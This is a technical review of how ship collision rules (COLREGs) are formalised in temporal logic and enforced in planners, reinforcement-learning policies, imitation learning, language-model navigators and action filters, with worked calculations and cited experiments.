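Suppose a program gives each manoeuvre one penalty point per degree of turn, one for every 10 m by which the ships pass closer than 926 m, and ten for crossing ahead, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. In the worked crossing, a 20-degree starboard turn scores about 39 points, a 30-degree starboard turn scores 30 and a 30-degree port turn scores 40, so the program correctly turns 30 degrees to starboard. If a shoal means that any starboard turn must be at least 45 degrees, the smallest one scores 45, so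 the program turns to port and crosses the other ship's bow. With a 20-point penalty for crossing ahead, it would have turned to starboard. Rule 15 does not specify how many degrees of extra turning are justified to avoid crossing ahead.

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, object to single scores mainly because changing one weight can change the ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to audit. Still, the method accounts for how slowly a ship responds, and Krasowski and Althoff cite an experiment at sea in which such a planner dealt with two other vessels. Patil and colleagues note that the computation grows with the amount of traffic and the length of the prediction.

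### The crossing rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic lets engineers state a duty and its timing without assigning a numerical penalty for breaking it. It adds three operators to ordinary logic. G(x) means x holds at every future moment, F(x) means x holds at some future moment, and x U y means x holds until y does. A time interval can limit an operator, so F[0,130](x) means x holds at some moment in the next 130 seconds.

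Krasowski and Althoff write rules for two power-driven vessels on the open sea, with no traffic lanes or fixed obstacles and with perfect measurements of the other ship. They build the give-way rule for a crossing from four statements:

1. **Collision possible.** Own ship's velocity lies in the velocity obstacle, and the ships are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within 420 s.
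2. **Crossing.** A collision is possible, and the other ship is in the right sector and points to the left.
3. **Persistent crossing.** There is no crossing now, but there will be one from the next time step until 60 s from now if both ships hold course and speed.
4. **Crossing manoeuvre.** Own ship has turned at least 20 degrees since the encounter began, and has turned to starboard.

The rule then reads:

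G( persistent crossing ⇒ ( F[0,130] crossing manoeuvre ∧ F[60,200] ¬collision possible ) )

The arrow means "if ... then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever a lasting crossing begins, own ship must make its starboard turn within 130 s, and the risk of collision must be over at some moment between 60 and 200 s. The 130 s limit is the 60 s reaction time plus 70 s for manoeuvring, and the 200 s limit includes the manoeuvring time twice.

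The formula is precise only because its writers chose numbers for it and for its companion rules:

| Notion in the rules | Number chosen |
|---|---|
| How far ahead a risk of collision counts | 420 s |
| Time to decide whether an encounter will last | 60 s |
| Time to manoeuvre | 70 s |
| Smallest turn that others will notice | 20° |
| "Nearly reciprocal" | Within 5° |
| Keeping one's course | Turning less than 10° |
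| "Safe distance" | Two lengths of the other ship |
| How far ahead the software looks for an emergency | 180 s |

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) adopt several of these values and describe them as based on domain knowledge of the open sea. The values also have to be compatible with one another. For example, if the software detected crossings too late, the emergency rule would interrupt an ordinary give-way turn. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the values by hand to prevent this, and they leave to future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied.

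### The formula applied to the worked crossing

At the start of the worked crossing, the ships are 4,243 m apart and closing at 9.90 m/s. They would have to close at 10.10 m/s to cover that distance within the 420 s horizon, so under the formula no collision is possible yet. Under Rule 7's bearing test there is already a risk, because the bearing is steady. About 9 s later, the distance has fallen to 4,158 m and the formula's horizon test is met. Under the formula, own ship's duty to give way begins then, although no regulation specifies that time.

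Krasowski and Althoff use time steps of 10 s, so the example starts at the last step before the crossing exists, and the formula's intervals run from there. Own ship has until 130 s to turn. The collision is then 299 s away, almost exactly the five minutes at which the other ship may have to act for itself, by the judges' figures. A ship could meet the formula's deadline and still be seven minutes late by the judges' 12-minute figure for giving way.

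A 20-degree starboard turn at the start meets the turning requirement and leaves 740 m between the ships. That is a "safe distance" under Krasowski and Althoff's definition but not under that of Müller and colleagues. Krasowski and Althoff draw a circle around the other ship with a radius of three times its length, so that two lengths stay clear. For a 175 m ship, the radius is 525 m. Müller and colleagues keep the values of 420 s, 60 s and 20 degrees but give each ship a protected zone of 900 m, so the ships' centres must stay 1,800 m apart.

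| Standard | Radius around the other ship | Smallest turn that clears it | 20° turn (740 m) | 30° turn (1,100 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and Althoff, 175 m ship | 525 m | 14° | Clear | Clear |
| English judges, passing astern | 926 m | 25° | Too close | Clear |
| Müller and colleagues | 1,800 m | 50° | Too close | Too close |

All three columns on turning assume that own ship turns at the start. If it waits until the 130 s limit, a 20-degree turn leaves about 510 m, which is just inside the smallest circle.

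Tying the distance to the other ship's length also gives small craft oddly little clearance. A container ship would have to stay only about 20 m from a boat the size of the 9.9 m trawler Serinah. Both sets of researchers can truthfully report that a ship complied with their crossing rule, even though the same track may pass one test and fail the other.

### Robustness

Robustness is the signed margin by which a track meets or breaks a formula, positive if the track complies and negative if it does not. It shows whether a ship complied comfortably or barely, which a true-or-false answer does not. Each basic test in a formula has its own margin, and the formula's operators combine these margins in fixed ways. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

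Margins in degrees can't be compared directly with margins in metres per second, so Müller and colleagues convert everything to seconds. They divide each margin by the ship's maximum speed, turning rate or acceleration, which gives roughly the time the ship would need to reach the boundary. At the start of the worked crossing, the closing speed is 0.20 m/s too low to meet the horizon test. Dividing by their maximum acceleration of 0.12 m/s² gives a margin of −1.7 s. A 30-degree turn exceeds the 20-degree minimum by 10 degrees, which at their maximum turning rate of 0.015 radians per second gives +12 s. A 15-degree turn scores −6 s. A turn of exactly 20 degrees scores zero, which is enough for Krasowski and Althoff but not for Müller and colleagues, who require a positive margin.

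Right after a 30-degree turn, own ship scores +12 s for turning but about −17 s for ending the risk, because it would still pass within 1,800 m. The formula joins the two conditions with "and", so the overall score is the lower of the two. The −17 s comes from the horizon test, because the quickest way to make "collision possible" false is to reduce the closing speed by 2 m/s. That would push the conflict more than 420 s into the future without removing it. Good scores therefore need to be checked as carefully as the formula that produces them.

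An "if ... then" rule has a further weakness, because its margin is the larger of two numbers, one for how far the ship is from the encounter and one for how well it manoeuvred. A ship that never meets another gets a high score without turning. This is vacuous compliance, or satisfying the rule only because the encounter never arose. Müller and colleagues therefore compute the two margins separately. Robustness also helps find failures, because a search program can look for encounters that push the margin below zero.

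The margin depends on the other ship's predicted motion, so uncertainty in the prediction makes the margin uncertain too. *pacSTL* (2025) replaces the single number with a lower and an upper bound and demonstrates the method on a head-on encounter. If the lower bound is positive, the ship complies for every motion in the predicted range. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, the method cannot determine whether the ship complies.

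Fuzzy logic handles borderline cases by giving a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so a meeting might count as 0.6 head-on and 0.4 crossing. This suits a phrase like "nearly reciprocal", but fuzzy controllers commonly blend the actions that their rules recommend. Suppose another ship approaches from 4 degrees to port. Own ship should turn to starboard, say by 30 degrees, if the meeting is head-on, and hold its course if it is a crossing. Weighting the two actions by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an 18-degree turn, which other crews may not notice. Rule 14 instead requires the full head-on response whenever there is doubt. A designer could have the controller choose the action with the higher degree of truth, but that brings back a sharp cut-off.

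### The stand-on rule and emergencies

Krasowski and Althoff formalise the stand-on duty as follows:

G( stand-on ⇒ ( no turning U ¬stand-on ) )

While own ship is the stand-on vessel, it must not turn by 10 degrees or more. The formula does not restrict speed, although Rule 17 also requires a constant speed. Their software allows only one command in this state, zero turning with zero acceleration, which also keeps the speed constant.

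The emergency rule has priority over the stand-on rule, so own ship stops waiting once an emergency begins. An emergency exists if the other ship could reach own ship's predicted position within the next 180 s, assuming own ship holds course and speed while the other ship accelerates in any direction within set limits. For two 175-metre ships in the worked crossing, a rough calculation puts the start of the emergency about four minutes before the collision.

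The timing does not fit Rule 17 well for the other ship, which is the stand-on vessel in that crossing. Under the formula, it may turn freely until 420 s (seven minutes) before the collision and must then hold its course for almost three minutes. By the judges' figures, a stand-on vessel may begin to act for itself at some point between nine and five minutes before the collision, so the ship may have to hold its course under the formula after Rule 17 would let it turn. Lercher and colleagues reuse the formulas and also describe only the later stage, when the stand-on vessel must act.

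The earlier permission is harder to encode than a duty because temporal logic states what must happen. Engineers could include it by weakening the stand-on rule so that own ship must hold its course only until the other ship misses the deadline in its give-way formula. They would then need to decide whether a missed deadline is the point at which it becomes "apparent" that the other ship is not acting.

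The emergency rule itself reads:

G( emergency ⇒ ( emergency manoeuvre U emergency resolved ) )

Krasowski and Althoff interpret the duty as minimising the risk of collision. They found nothing in the COLREGs on how to measure that risk and concluded that they could not specify this requirement formally or verify it. Instead they wrote a controller with three responses. If the other ship is nearly ahead and approaching, own ship turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is nearly astern and a short burst of speed would be enough, own ship accelerates. In all other cases, own ship steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. The "emergency manoeuvre" in the formula is whatever this controller does. Satisfying the rule therefore shows that the controller ran, but another manoeuvre might have been safer.

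The definition of "emergency resolved" appears to contain an error. The prose requires the other ship to be behind own ship, moving away, and at a distance *larger* than a set minimum, which is two lengths of own ship or 350 m. In the preprint, the formula requires the distance to be *less than or equal to* that minimum. Taken literally, the formula would keep own ship in emergency mode when the other ship is 1,000 m astern and moving away, but would release it at 300 m. The inequality is almost certainly a misprint. In the reported tests, the emergency controller was active in only about 6% of time steps, which suggests that the software follows the prose.

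The second condition is also flawed because it counts the other ship as moving away only if the two headings differ by at least 90 degrees. A slower ship falling behind on the same course never meets this condition, even though the gap keeps growing. Formal notation makes such mistakes easier for a reviewer to find, but a proof that software satisfies the formula would inherit them.

### Several vessels and shallow water

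In the three-ship crossing from the previous section, own ship has to give way to Ship B and stand on for Ship A. The formulas, applied to each pair of ships, require own ship to turn at least 20 degrees for B and less than 10 degrees for A. No track can satisfy both requirements. Krasowski and Althoff limit their method to two vessels for this reason, as do Müller and colleagues. Both teams call for new or extended rules.

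However, part of the contradiction comes from translating the rules into formulas, because the Ever Smart ruling lets a stand-on vessel follow another rule if its purpose is reasonably apparent. An exception in the stand-on formula could express this permission, but it would need to test what A's crew can tell about own ship's purpose, and none of these formalisations contains such a test.

Lercher and colleagues keep the pairwise formulas and add priorities. For each other ship, a ship has separate margins for avoiding collisions, giving way and standing on. Avoiding collisions ranks highest. Giving way and standing on are not ranked against each other, because they find no such ranking in the COLREGs. One track is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on one margin, it does better on a more important one. The software then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of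 tracks in which no ship could improve its own outcome by changing only its own track.

They tested seven encounters of two to four ships, and no ships collided. In one encounter, three ships form a triangle in which each must give way to one ship and stand on for another. All three turn to starboard and break their stand-on duties. An audit then classifies each violation as "unsatisfiable" if no available track would have obeyed the rule, or as "forced" if obeying it better would have worsened something of higher or unranked priority. The audit classified every violation in the seven encounters as forced.

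That finding is limited because the audit changes only one ship's track at a time, so it does not rule out that the ships could have complied better by changing tracks together. The audit also considers only a prepared list of tracks, 41 per ship in the triangle. Because the two kinds of duty are unranked, either can be used to justify breaking the other. In one four-ship encounter, the audit classed five violations as forced, including a ship's failure to give way to a fishing vessel.

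A regulator could narrow the choice by ranking duties. Lercher and colleagues describe ranking give-way duties above stand-on duties as a possible future change to the law, although many programs already do this and the Supreme Court's reading is close to it. They also tried ranking duties by the vessel classes in Rule 18. In a triangle with one fishing vessel, this cut the number of legally acceptable equilibria from 92 to 50 by removing those in which a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

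The method requires ships to exchange proposals and each commit to a complete track before the encounter begins, which they do not yet do. The version that reliably finds the best equilibrium needed 159 messages for the triangle. A simpler version averaged about 11 messages but could settle on a worse outcome. A trawler without AIS could not take part in either version.

For confined waters, Patil and colleagues extend the velocity obstacle method to shallow water. Their software covers each shallow area on the chart with circles and treats every circle as a stationary ship. It chooses the circles from a finite list of centres and radii, aiming to cover all sampled points in the shallows with few circles and little overlap into navigable water. Some overlap remains, and in a narrow channel, circles from both banks could close a gap that is open on the chart. The planner would then have no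 permitted velocity except a stop.

The circles show only where a ship would run aground. To formalise the narrow-channel rule as well, engineers would have to define "lining up" for an entrance in terms of position, heading and speed, and the courts have not set numerical values for these.

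## Learning to follow the rules

Engineers can build a formula for the crossing rule into a planner as a constraint. A policy trained by reinforcement learning instead learns to repeat whatever earned reward in training, so engineers reward it for obeying the rule, penalize it for breaking it, and train it on enough encounters where the rule applies. Other teams skip the reward and train a policy to copy the recorded behavior of ships, or give the text of the rules to a language model.

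### One reward, term by term

Müller and colleagues published a reward function with seven terms. Own ship crosses roughly 10 km of open sea in 15-second steps, has 20 minutes to arrive, and meets one other ship on the way.

| Term | When it counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every step | +0.0003 per metre closer to the goal |
| Heading away from the goal | Every step outside an encounter | −0.1 × (1 − cosine of the angle) |
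| Speed outside 7.5–10 m/s | Every step | −0.05 per m/s outside the range |
| Control effort | Every step | −0.05 × the squared size of the command |
| Arrival | Once | +3 |
| Breaking the give-way rule | After each violation | At least −3 |
| Ships within 1,800 m | Once, and the voyage ends | At least −3 |

The larger of the last two penalties is 6 points. The heading term switches off during an encounter because it would otherwise penalize own ship for the turn that the rule requires.

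A detour loses the ship few points under this reward. Over 10 km the progress term adds up to about 3 points by any route, provided the ship arrives. A detour loses points because training discounts each reward by 1% for every step it lies in the future. Arrival after 65 steps, or about 16 minutes, is worth 3 × 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 1.56 points at the start of the voyage. A detour of ten steps (two and a half minutes) lowers this to 1.41 and delays the progress points, which reduces their value by up to another 0.2. The total loss is at most about 0.35 points.

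If own ship ignores a crossing that begins 150 s into the voyage, the penalty arrives at step 24. Discounted to the start of the voyage, it is at least 3 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 2.4 points, so the policy earns more by giving way. If the penalty were 0.3 instead of 3, the discounted loss would be only 0.24 points, and the policy would earn more by breaking the rule and avoiding the detour. The COLREGs do not specify how large the penalty should be relative to the points lost by a detour.

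The penalty comes late because the software must wait 210 s after an encounter begins to check whether own ship turned in time and ended the risk. Müller and colleagues check the rule repeatedly during the voyage because a single check at the end would make it hard to link the penalty to a turn that own ship failed to make many minutes earlier. They include only the duties to give way in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, so the policy gets no reward for holding its course as the stand-on vessel.

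### Other ways to score the rules

In 2021, Larsen and colleagues penalised a collision risk index between 0 and 1 instead of writing out the rules. The index combined the CPA, the distance and bearing of the other ship, and how directly it was heading for own ship. It reflected the rules by treating ships to starboard as riskier. A ship 60 degrees to starboard added 0.16 to the index for its bearing, compared with 0.04 for one 60 degrees to port, which encouraged own ship to turn until the other was on its port side. Weights from the literature did not produce the right behaviour, so the researchers tuned the weights by hand. They also added the heading term to discourage own ship from crossing ahead. The policy then behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three two-ship encounters, but the angles varied by only 5 degrees either way between runs.

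More recently, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded compliance directly in *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm*. Their policy receives 500 points for satisfying the COLREGs and 1,000 for arriving, and loses one point per step, so compliance is worth a delay of about 500 steps. Unlike a penalty, a bonus carries the risk that a policy will seek out encounters to earn more of it.

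Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the policy on fixed obstacles, and in one crossing and one head-on meeting. Their crossing test appears to have the duties reversed. Own ship heads northeast, and the other ship starts 3,000 m due north of it, heading southeast. The other ship is 45 degrees off own ship's port bow, so own ship is the stand-on vessel and should at first hold its course. The policy turns to starboard early, and Zhao and colleagues present this as compliance with Rule 15. Their software puts crossings from port and starboard in the same class, which may explain the mistake. They leave a comparison with a policy trained without the bonus for later work, so it is unclear whether the bonus caused the turn.

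The reward in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) has a rule term that applies only when another vessel enters a zone around own ship. This limits the term to relevant traffic, but a policy that keeps other vessels out of the zone by turning to port early loses no reward under it.

Some teams leave the rules out of the reward. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) gives 200 points for arrival, −300 for a collision, −50 for running out of time and −0.01 per step, plus a penalty for predicted risk. A separate controller then adjusts the policy's command to account for the COLREGs. Under the outcome terms alone, a dash that ends in a collision with probability p and otherwise in arrival scores 200 − 500p on average. This is better than the −50 for certainly running out of time whenever p is below one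 half. The risk penalty and the controller have to compensate for this, and a reviewer who checked only that the collision penalty is larger than the arrival reward could easily miss the problem.

### Vacuous compliance

Counting the voyages in which a trained policy followed a rule overstates its compliance, because the count includes vacuous compliance, meaning voyages in which the encounter covered by the rule never arose.

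The size of the distortion depends on how rare encounters are. If a rule applies in a share e of voyages, and the policy complies in a share c of those, then

overall compliance = 1 − e(1 − c)

Müller and colleagues tested an ordinary policy, trained on random encounters, in 10,000 random scenarios, and it complied with the rules in 95.7% of them. But a rule applied in only 21.0% of the scenarios, so a policy that broke the rule every time one applied would still have scored 79%. In the scenarios where a rule applied, the tested policy complied 78.3% of the time.

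Rule violations are rare, which weakens training as well as testing. The ordinary policy broke a rule in 4.3% of random voyages. At 3 to 6 points per violation, it loses an average of 0.13 to 0.26 points per voyage. Ignoring discounting, it could gain as much by raising its arrival rate by four to nine percentage points. The penalty for a single violation is large enough to make giving way worthwhile, but it occurs too rarely in training to shape the policy strongly.

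A policy can have a low encounter rate and still comply with the rules, because the steering duties apply only when there is a risk of collision and a ship may lawfully change course well before one develops. But the policy's choices then determine which encounters count towards its compliance rate. If one policy avoids difficult crossings and another sails into them, their compliance rates are measured on different encounters. A fairer comparison would start both policies in the same encounter, with a risk of collision already present.

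### Training on encounters that the policy fails

Müller and colleagues address the shortage of useful practice with falsification, an automated search for scenarios in which a system breaks its specification. Engineers normally use falsification to test a finished system. Here the search runs throughout training, and each round has the same steps:

1. The software draws 16 starting situations, with positions, headings and speeds that make a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter likely.
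2. For each one, it searches for steering and speed commands for the other ship that make the current policy break the rule. It simulates up to 320 candidates and stops early if one succeeds.
3. The resulting scenarios enter a pool of 1,024, where they replace the oldest.
4. The policy practises on scenarios drawn at random from the pool, and the training algorithm updates it.

The search uses the two robustness margins from the previous section. Until an encounter arises, the software reduces the first margin, which measures how far the scenario is from an encounter. Once an encounter exists, it reduces the second, the margin by which own ship carries out the manoeuvre. A large constant added to the first margin ranks any scenario with an encounter ahead of any without one.

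The other ship must also obey the rules. If it is the stand-on vessel in a crossing or is being overtaken, it must hold its course and speed. In a head-on meeting, it must turn about 20 degrees to starboard within 75 s, hold that course for another 75 s and then return. Without these requirements, the search could make the other ship swerve into own ship at the last moment. The policy would learn little about the COLREGs from an encounter in which the other ship caused the violation.

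Because 16 scenarios enter the pool each round, each one leaves after 64 rounds. The pool therefore reflects the policy's current weaknesses, but a weakness that training fixed early can return unnoticed unless the search finds it again.

Müller and colleagues trained three policies this way, each with a different search method, and repeated every training run ten times. They tested all the policies on random scenarios and on 10,000 adversarial ones taken from the training pools.

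| | Random: ordinary policy | Random: retrained policies | Adversarial: ordinary policy | Adversarial: retrained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 33–38% | 66.1% | 47–50% |
| Complied, all voyages | 95.7% | 96–97% | 57.6% | 87% |
| Complied where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89–90% | 35.9% | 72–73% |

On random scenarios, the retrained policies broke the rule in about 10% of the encounters where it applied, down from about 22%. But they also got into more of these encounters, so the share of all voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. That drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

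The gain is clearer on adversarial scenarios, where violations fell from 42% of voyages to 13%. The retrained policies had the advantage of having practised on similar scenarios, but the search had picked these ones to defeat their earlier versions. They still broke the rule in more than a quarter of the adversarial encounters where it applied. Falsification improved the policy but was far from guaranteeing compliance, and Müller and colleagues propose adding a safeguard that checks each action before the ship carries it out.

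### What the better compliance cost

In random scenarios, the ordinary policy reached its goal in 75.1% of voyages, compared with 44% to 47% for the retrained policies. In adversarial scenarios, all the policies reached their goals in 26% to 31% of voyages.

Müller and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal. The retrained policies make larger turns, especially when crossing and overtaking, and the deadline leaves little time for them. At 10 m/s, the fastest speed without a penalty, own ship covers 12 km in the 20 minutes allowed, so on a typical 10 km voyage it misses the deadline if its detour exceeds about 2 km. That failure is a delay, not an accident, but a voyage also fails if the ships come within 1,800 m of each other. The published arrival rates do not separate the two kinds of failure.

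The trade-off between compliance and arrival cannot explain every missed goal. One retrained policy missed its goal in 54.4% of random voyages, but a rule applied in only 37.6%, so at least 16.8% of its voyages failed with no rule in force. For the other two, the minimum is 19% and 23%, compared with 4% for the ordinary policy. The retrained policies seem to have become worse at basic navigation, perhaps because their training pools held so few uneventful voyages. They also used training settings that Müller and colleagues had tuned for the ordinary policy over 90 runs. Adding uneventful voyages to the pools and retuning the settings might help the policies reach their goals more often without reducing compliance.

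Engineers would not leave a policy in service unchanged if it missed half its goals. The quickest fix is to raise the reward for arrival, but this makes the penalty for a violation smaller by comparison. After any such change, they would have to measure compliance again in encounters where a rule applies, because the overall compliance rate would hardly change.

### Copying recorded traffic

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded ship movements, without a reward. The network learns to predict what a ship did next from the situation it was in. AIS archives contain an enormous number of examples, including local habits that the COLREGs do not describe.

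*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to imitate ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, using 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels. The policies learned from traffic recorded between January and September 2024 and were tested on voyages from October to December. In each test, the policy steered a cargo ship or tanker every 10 s while the surrounding ships repeated their recorded tracks. Across four anchorage areas, the main policy reached its goal in 78% to 93% of voyages, but the ship it steered overlapped another ship's hull in 20% to 45% of voyages.

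The imitator did far worse than the mariners it copied, who had made the same voyages safely. In one area its median closest distance to another hull was 8.5 m, compared with 76 m for the recorded ships. Small errors take an imitator into positions that the recorded ships never occupied, where it has no example to follow, and the errors then grow. Staying closer to the recorded tracks did not solve the problem. In one area, a model that forecast the whole track at the start did stay closer, but it arrived in only 53% of voyages, compared with 89% for the main imitator.

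Some collisions in such a test could count unfairly against the policy, because a replayed ship cannot move out of the way. This is a minor factor in the anchorages. The published figures for one area imply that roughly five in six of the imitator's collisions there were with anchored ships.

Further training with RL raised arrivals in the anchorages by 2 to 8 percentage points and left collision rates almost unchanged. Adding a layer that checked the policy's planned moves against short forecasts cut collisions to 1–3%. In one area of traffic lanes, copies of the policy steered every qualifying ship at once. There, a form of RL that kept the policy close to the imitator reduced collisions from 11% to 7% of voyages, but arrivals fell from 94% to 43%, an even steeper drop than in Müller and colleagues' experiment.

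Pham and colleagues measured arrivals, collisions, distances, tracking error and the plausibility of the ship's motion, but not compliance with the COLREGs. The policy observes only ships within one nautical mile, which would make parts of the rules hard to follow. At that range, the two ships in the worked crossing would be about three minutes from collision, whereas English judges expect the give-way vessel to act about 12 minutes before. The range may be adequate among slow ships in an anchorage, but a policy with the same inputs could not give way early in open water.

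Imitation learning also copies violations of the rules. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. AIS archives include the tracks of such ships along with those of other ships. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2024) uses the records of a 2015 collision off Cape Kodomari, Japan, in which the give-way vessel took no avoiding action and the stand-on vessel misread its intention. A network trained to reproduce those tracks would learn to hold its course when it should give way.

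Engineers can filter the data. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) describes an earlier network that learned collision avoidance for uncrewed vessels from successful encounters only. But a ship can avoid a collision and still break the rules, and the 30-degree port turn in the worked crossing would pass this filter. Running the temporal-logic formulas over the archive would remove more violations, at least in simple two-ship encounters. Neither filter could restore what AIS leaves out, such as the small boat that a ship turned to avoid or the radio call that settled which ship would pass first.

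### Language models given the rules

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can take the text of the COLREGs as input, along with facts that an ordinary policy has no input for. For example, Müller and colleagues' policy receives eleven numbers about own ship, the other ship and the goal, so its input cannot include the presence of fishing nets to starboard.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Navigation-GPT*. Their system uses two language models. The larger one breaks the task into steps and calls conventional tools, which read the sensors and calculate the CPA. The smaller one, which had extra training on 150,000 three-ship situations with answers that experienced captains had refined and checked, recommends a manoeuvre. The larger model then reviews the recommendation.

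With nets to starboard, the smaller model still recommended its usual starboard turn. The larger model rejected the turn and recommended slowing down or stopping, which Rule 8 allows, although the developers had written no instruction for this case. When another ship approached from port and failed to give way, the system held its course until it judged that one ship alone could no longer resolve the situation, the point at which Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to act. It then turned to starboard.

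These are individual simulated encounters, and Ma and colleagues do not give a success rate over many runs. In one head-on meeting with a ship that failed to turn, own ship correctly turned to starboard but passed only 0.16 nautical miles away. That is about 300 m, roughly the length of the simulated tanker and a third of the half mile that English judges expect. The system's instructions can also be as vague as the rules. In an overtaking encounter, one instruction was to "reduce speed or maintain a safe current speed", which does not give a speed controller a definite command.

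The training data need the same scrutiny. One printed example describes two ships 2,726 m apart, meeting head-on at 4.2 and 5.2 knots. They would reach their closest point of approach in about 9.4 minutes, but the example gives 11.1. A captain can confirm that a starboard turn is right without noticing that the time is wrong, and the model learns from both the turn and the time.

Ma and colleagues also tested a version of DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, in place of their system. Without the tools, it miscalculated the CPA and made unnecessary manoeuvres. With them, it avoided the other ships but took an average of 58 s per decision, compared with 15 s for Navigation-GPT. At the closing speed in the worked crossing, the distance between the ships shrinks by about 570 m in 58 s and 150 m in 15 s. Either delay is tolerable 12 minutes before a collision, but much less so in a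 late emergency.

In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem put the principles of the COLREGs into a language model's instructions and give it calculated risk indices. The model names the type of encounter, chooses a manoeuvre and explains the choice, and a conventional controller carries out the manoeuvre. They tested the system on a simulated high-speed ship in all 22 Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters of increasing difficulty, and also ran it in real time on a low-cost processor.

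Agyei and colleagues let the model use judgement where the rules are ambiguous. This suits a phrase like "ample time", but they also treat the overtaking boundary, 22.5 degrees behind the beam, as guidance that depends on context. Rule 13 states that angle exactly, and it decides which ship must keep clear. If the model on one ship shifts the boundary and the crew of the other ship does not, both ships may stand on. The explanation would show a reviewer afterwards why the model made its choice, but the other crew would not see it during the encounter.

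*Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* (Silwal and Dubey, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in five multi-vessel encounters. Each model received a minimal, moderate or detailed description, with ten trials of each combination. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's results depended on how clear the description was. All three were limited in their ability to choose actions that comply with the COLREGs, so for language models too, avoiding a collision proved easier than following the rules. Newer models may well do better, but showing this would take many more trials per encounter, because even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

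## Allowing a learned policy only verified actions

A policy trained with rewards, recorded traffic or written instructions can still turn to port in a crossing where it should turn to starboard. An action filter prevents this by letting the policy choose only actions that software has already verified against a formal specification, a technique called action masking. In 2024, Krasowski and Althoff published a filter that enforces their temporal-logic formulas for the COLREGs, with a proof that own ship's track satisfies them. Later filters for vessels drop some of the assumptions behind that proof, but they guarantee distance from other vessels rather than compliance with the rules.

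### How the filter works

Each of the policy's actions combines one of seven turning rates with one of seven accelerations. The filter identifies which of these 49 combinations comply with the rules and sets the probability of the others to zero, so the policy picks only from the compliant ones. To decide which rule applies, the software uses a statechart, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them.

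| State | Condition | What the policy may choose |
|---|---|---|
| No encounter | No collision is possible | Any of the 49 combinations |
| Stand-on | Own ship must hold its course | Zero turning, zero acceleration |
| Give-way (crossing, head-on or overtaking) | Own ship must keep clear | Manoeuvres that pass a search |
| Emergency | The other ship could reach own ship within 180 s | Nothing; a separate controller steers |

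The give-way search has four steps:

1. It takes the turns that go in the required direction and change own ship's heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 s. Only the two fastest turning rates do this, and they produce turns of about 27 and 41 degrees.
2. It simulates each turn, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed.
3. It accepts a turn if the ships keep clear of each other throughout and no collision is possible at the end.
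4. If no turn passes, it adds another 40 s, in which own ship either keeps turning or sails straight at a steady or rising speed, and checks again. It gives up after 200 s.

In the worked crossing, both turns pass at the first attempt. The smaller one leaves about 930 m between the ships, well outside the 525 m circle that the formulas give for a 175 m ship. The policy therefore chooses between two starboard turns, and it has most of its freedom before and after the encounter.

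The filter is stricter than the COLREGs because every give-way manoeuvre it permits starts with a turn, while Rule 8 allows own ship to comply by slowing down alone. It is looser once a collision is no longer possible, because it then permits every action again, including a turn back towards the goal. A mariner under Rule 8 would keep checking until the other ship was past and clear. If the turn back recreates the danger, the statechart starts a new encounter.

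### Everywhere the other ship could be

The search relies on the other ship holding its course. Krasowski and Althoff defend this by arguing that the ordinary steering rules assume both ships comply. In case the other ship does not comply, their software also computes its reachable set, which contains every position the ship could occupy at a given time within specified limits on its speed and acceleration.

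They limit acceleration to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. Over t seconds, this can move a ship up to ½ × 0.045 × t² metres from where it would otherwise have been, which is 81 m after one minute, 324 m after two and 729 m after three. A speed limit of 10 m/s reduces how far ahead the region of possible positions extends. The software then enlarges the region to allow for the hull at every angle the ship could have turned to. If own ship's predicted position overlaps this region at any moment in the next 180 s, the statechart enters the emergency state.

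The reachable set determines when the emergency starts, but it does not show that own ship can escape. Escape depends on the emergency controller, which can use five times the acceleration available to the policy and can turn faster. If the emergency persists after the controller has turned own ship 90 degrees away from a ship ahead, it steers behind that ship's stern instead. Krasowski and Althoff do not prove that these manoeuvres succeed.

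### The 2024 experiment

Krasowski and Althoff built 2,000 two-ship encounters and held back 30% for testing. The ships started roughly 2,000 to 3,500 m from their closest encounter, at 3 to 7 m/s, and the other ship followed a nearly straight track. They trained three types of policy with ten random seeds each: one without a reward for following the rules, one with that reward, and one with both the reward and the filter. They also tested the first two with the filter added after training.

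| Policy, on the 600 test encounters | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per voyage | Time in emergency state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule reward, no filter | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward, no filter | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Rule reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Rule reward and filter throughout | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

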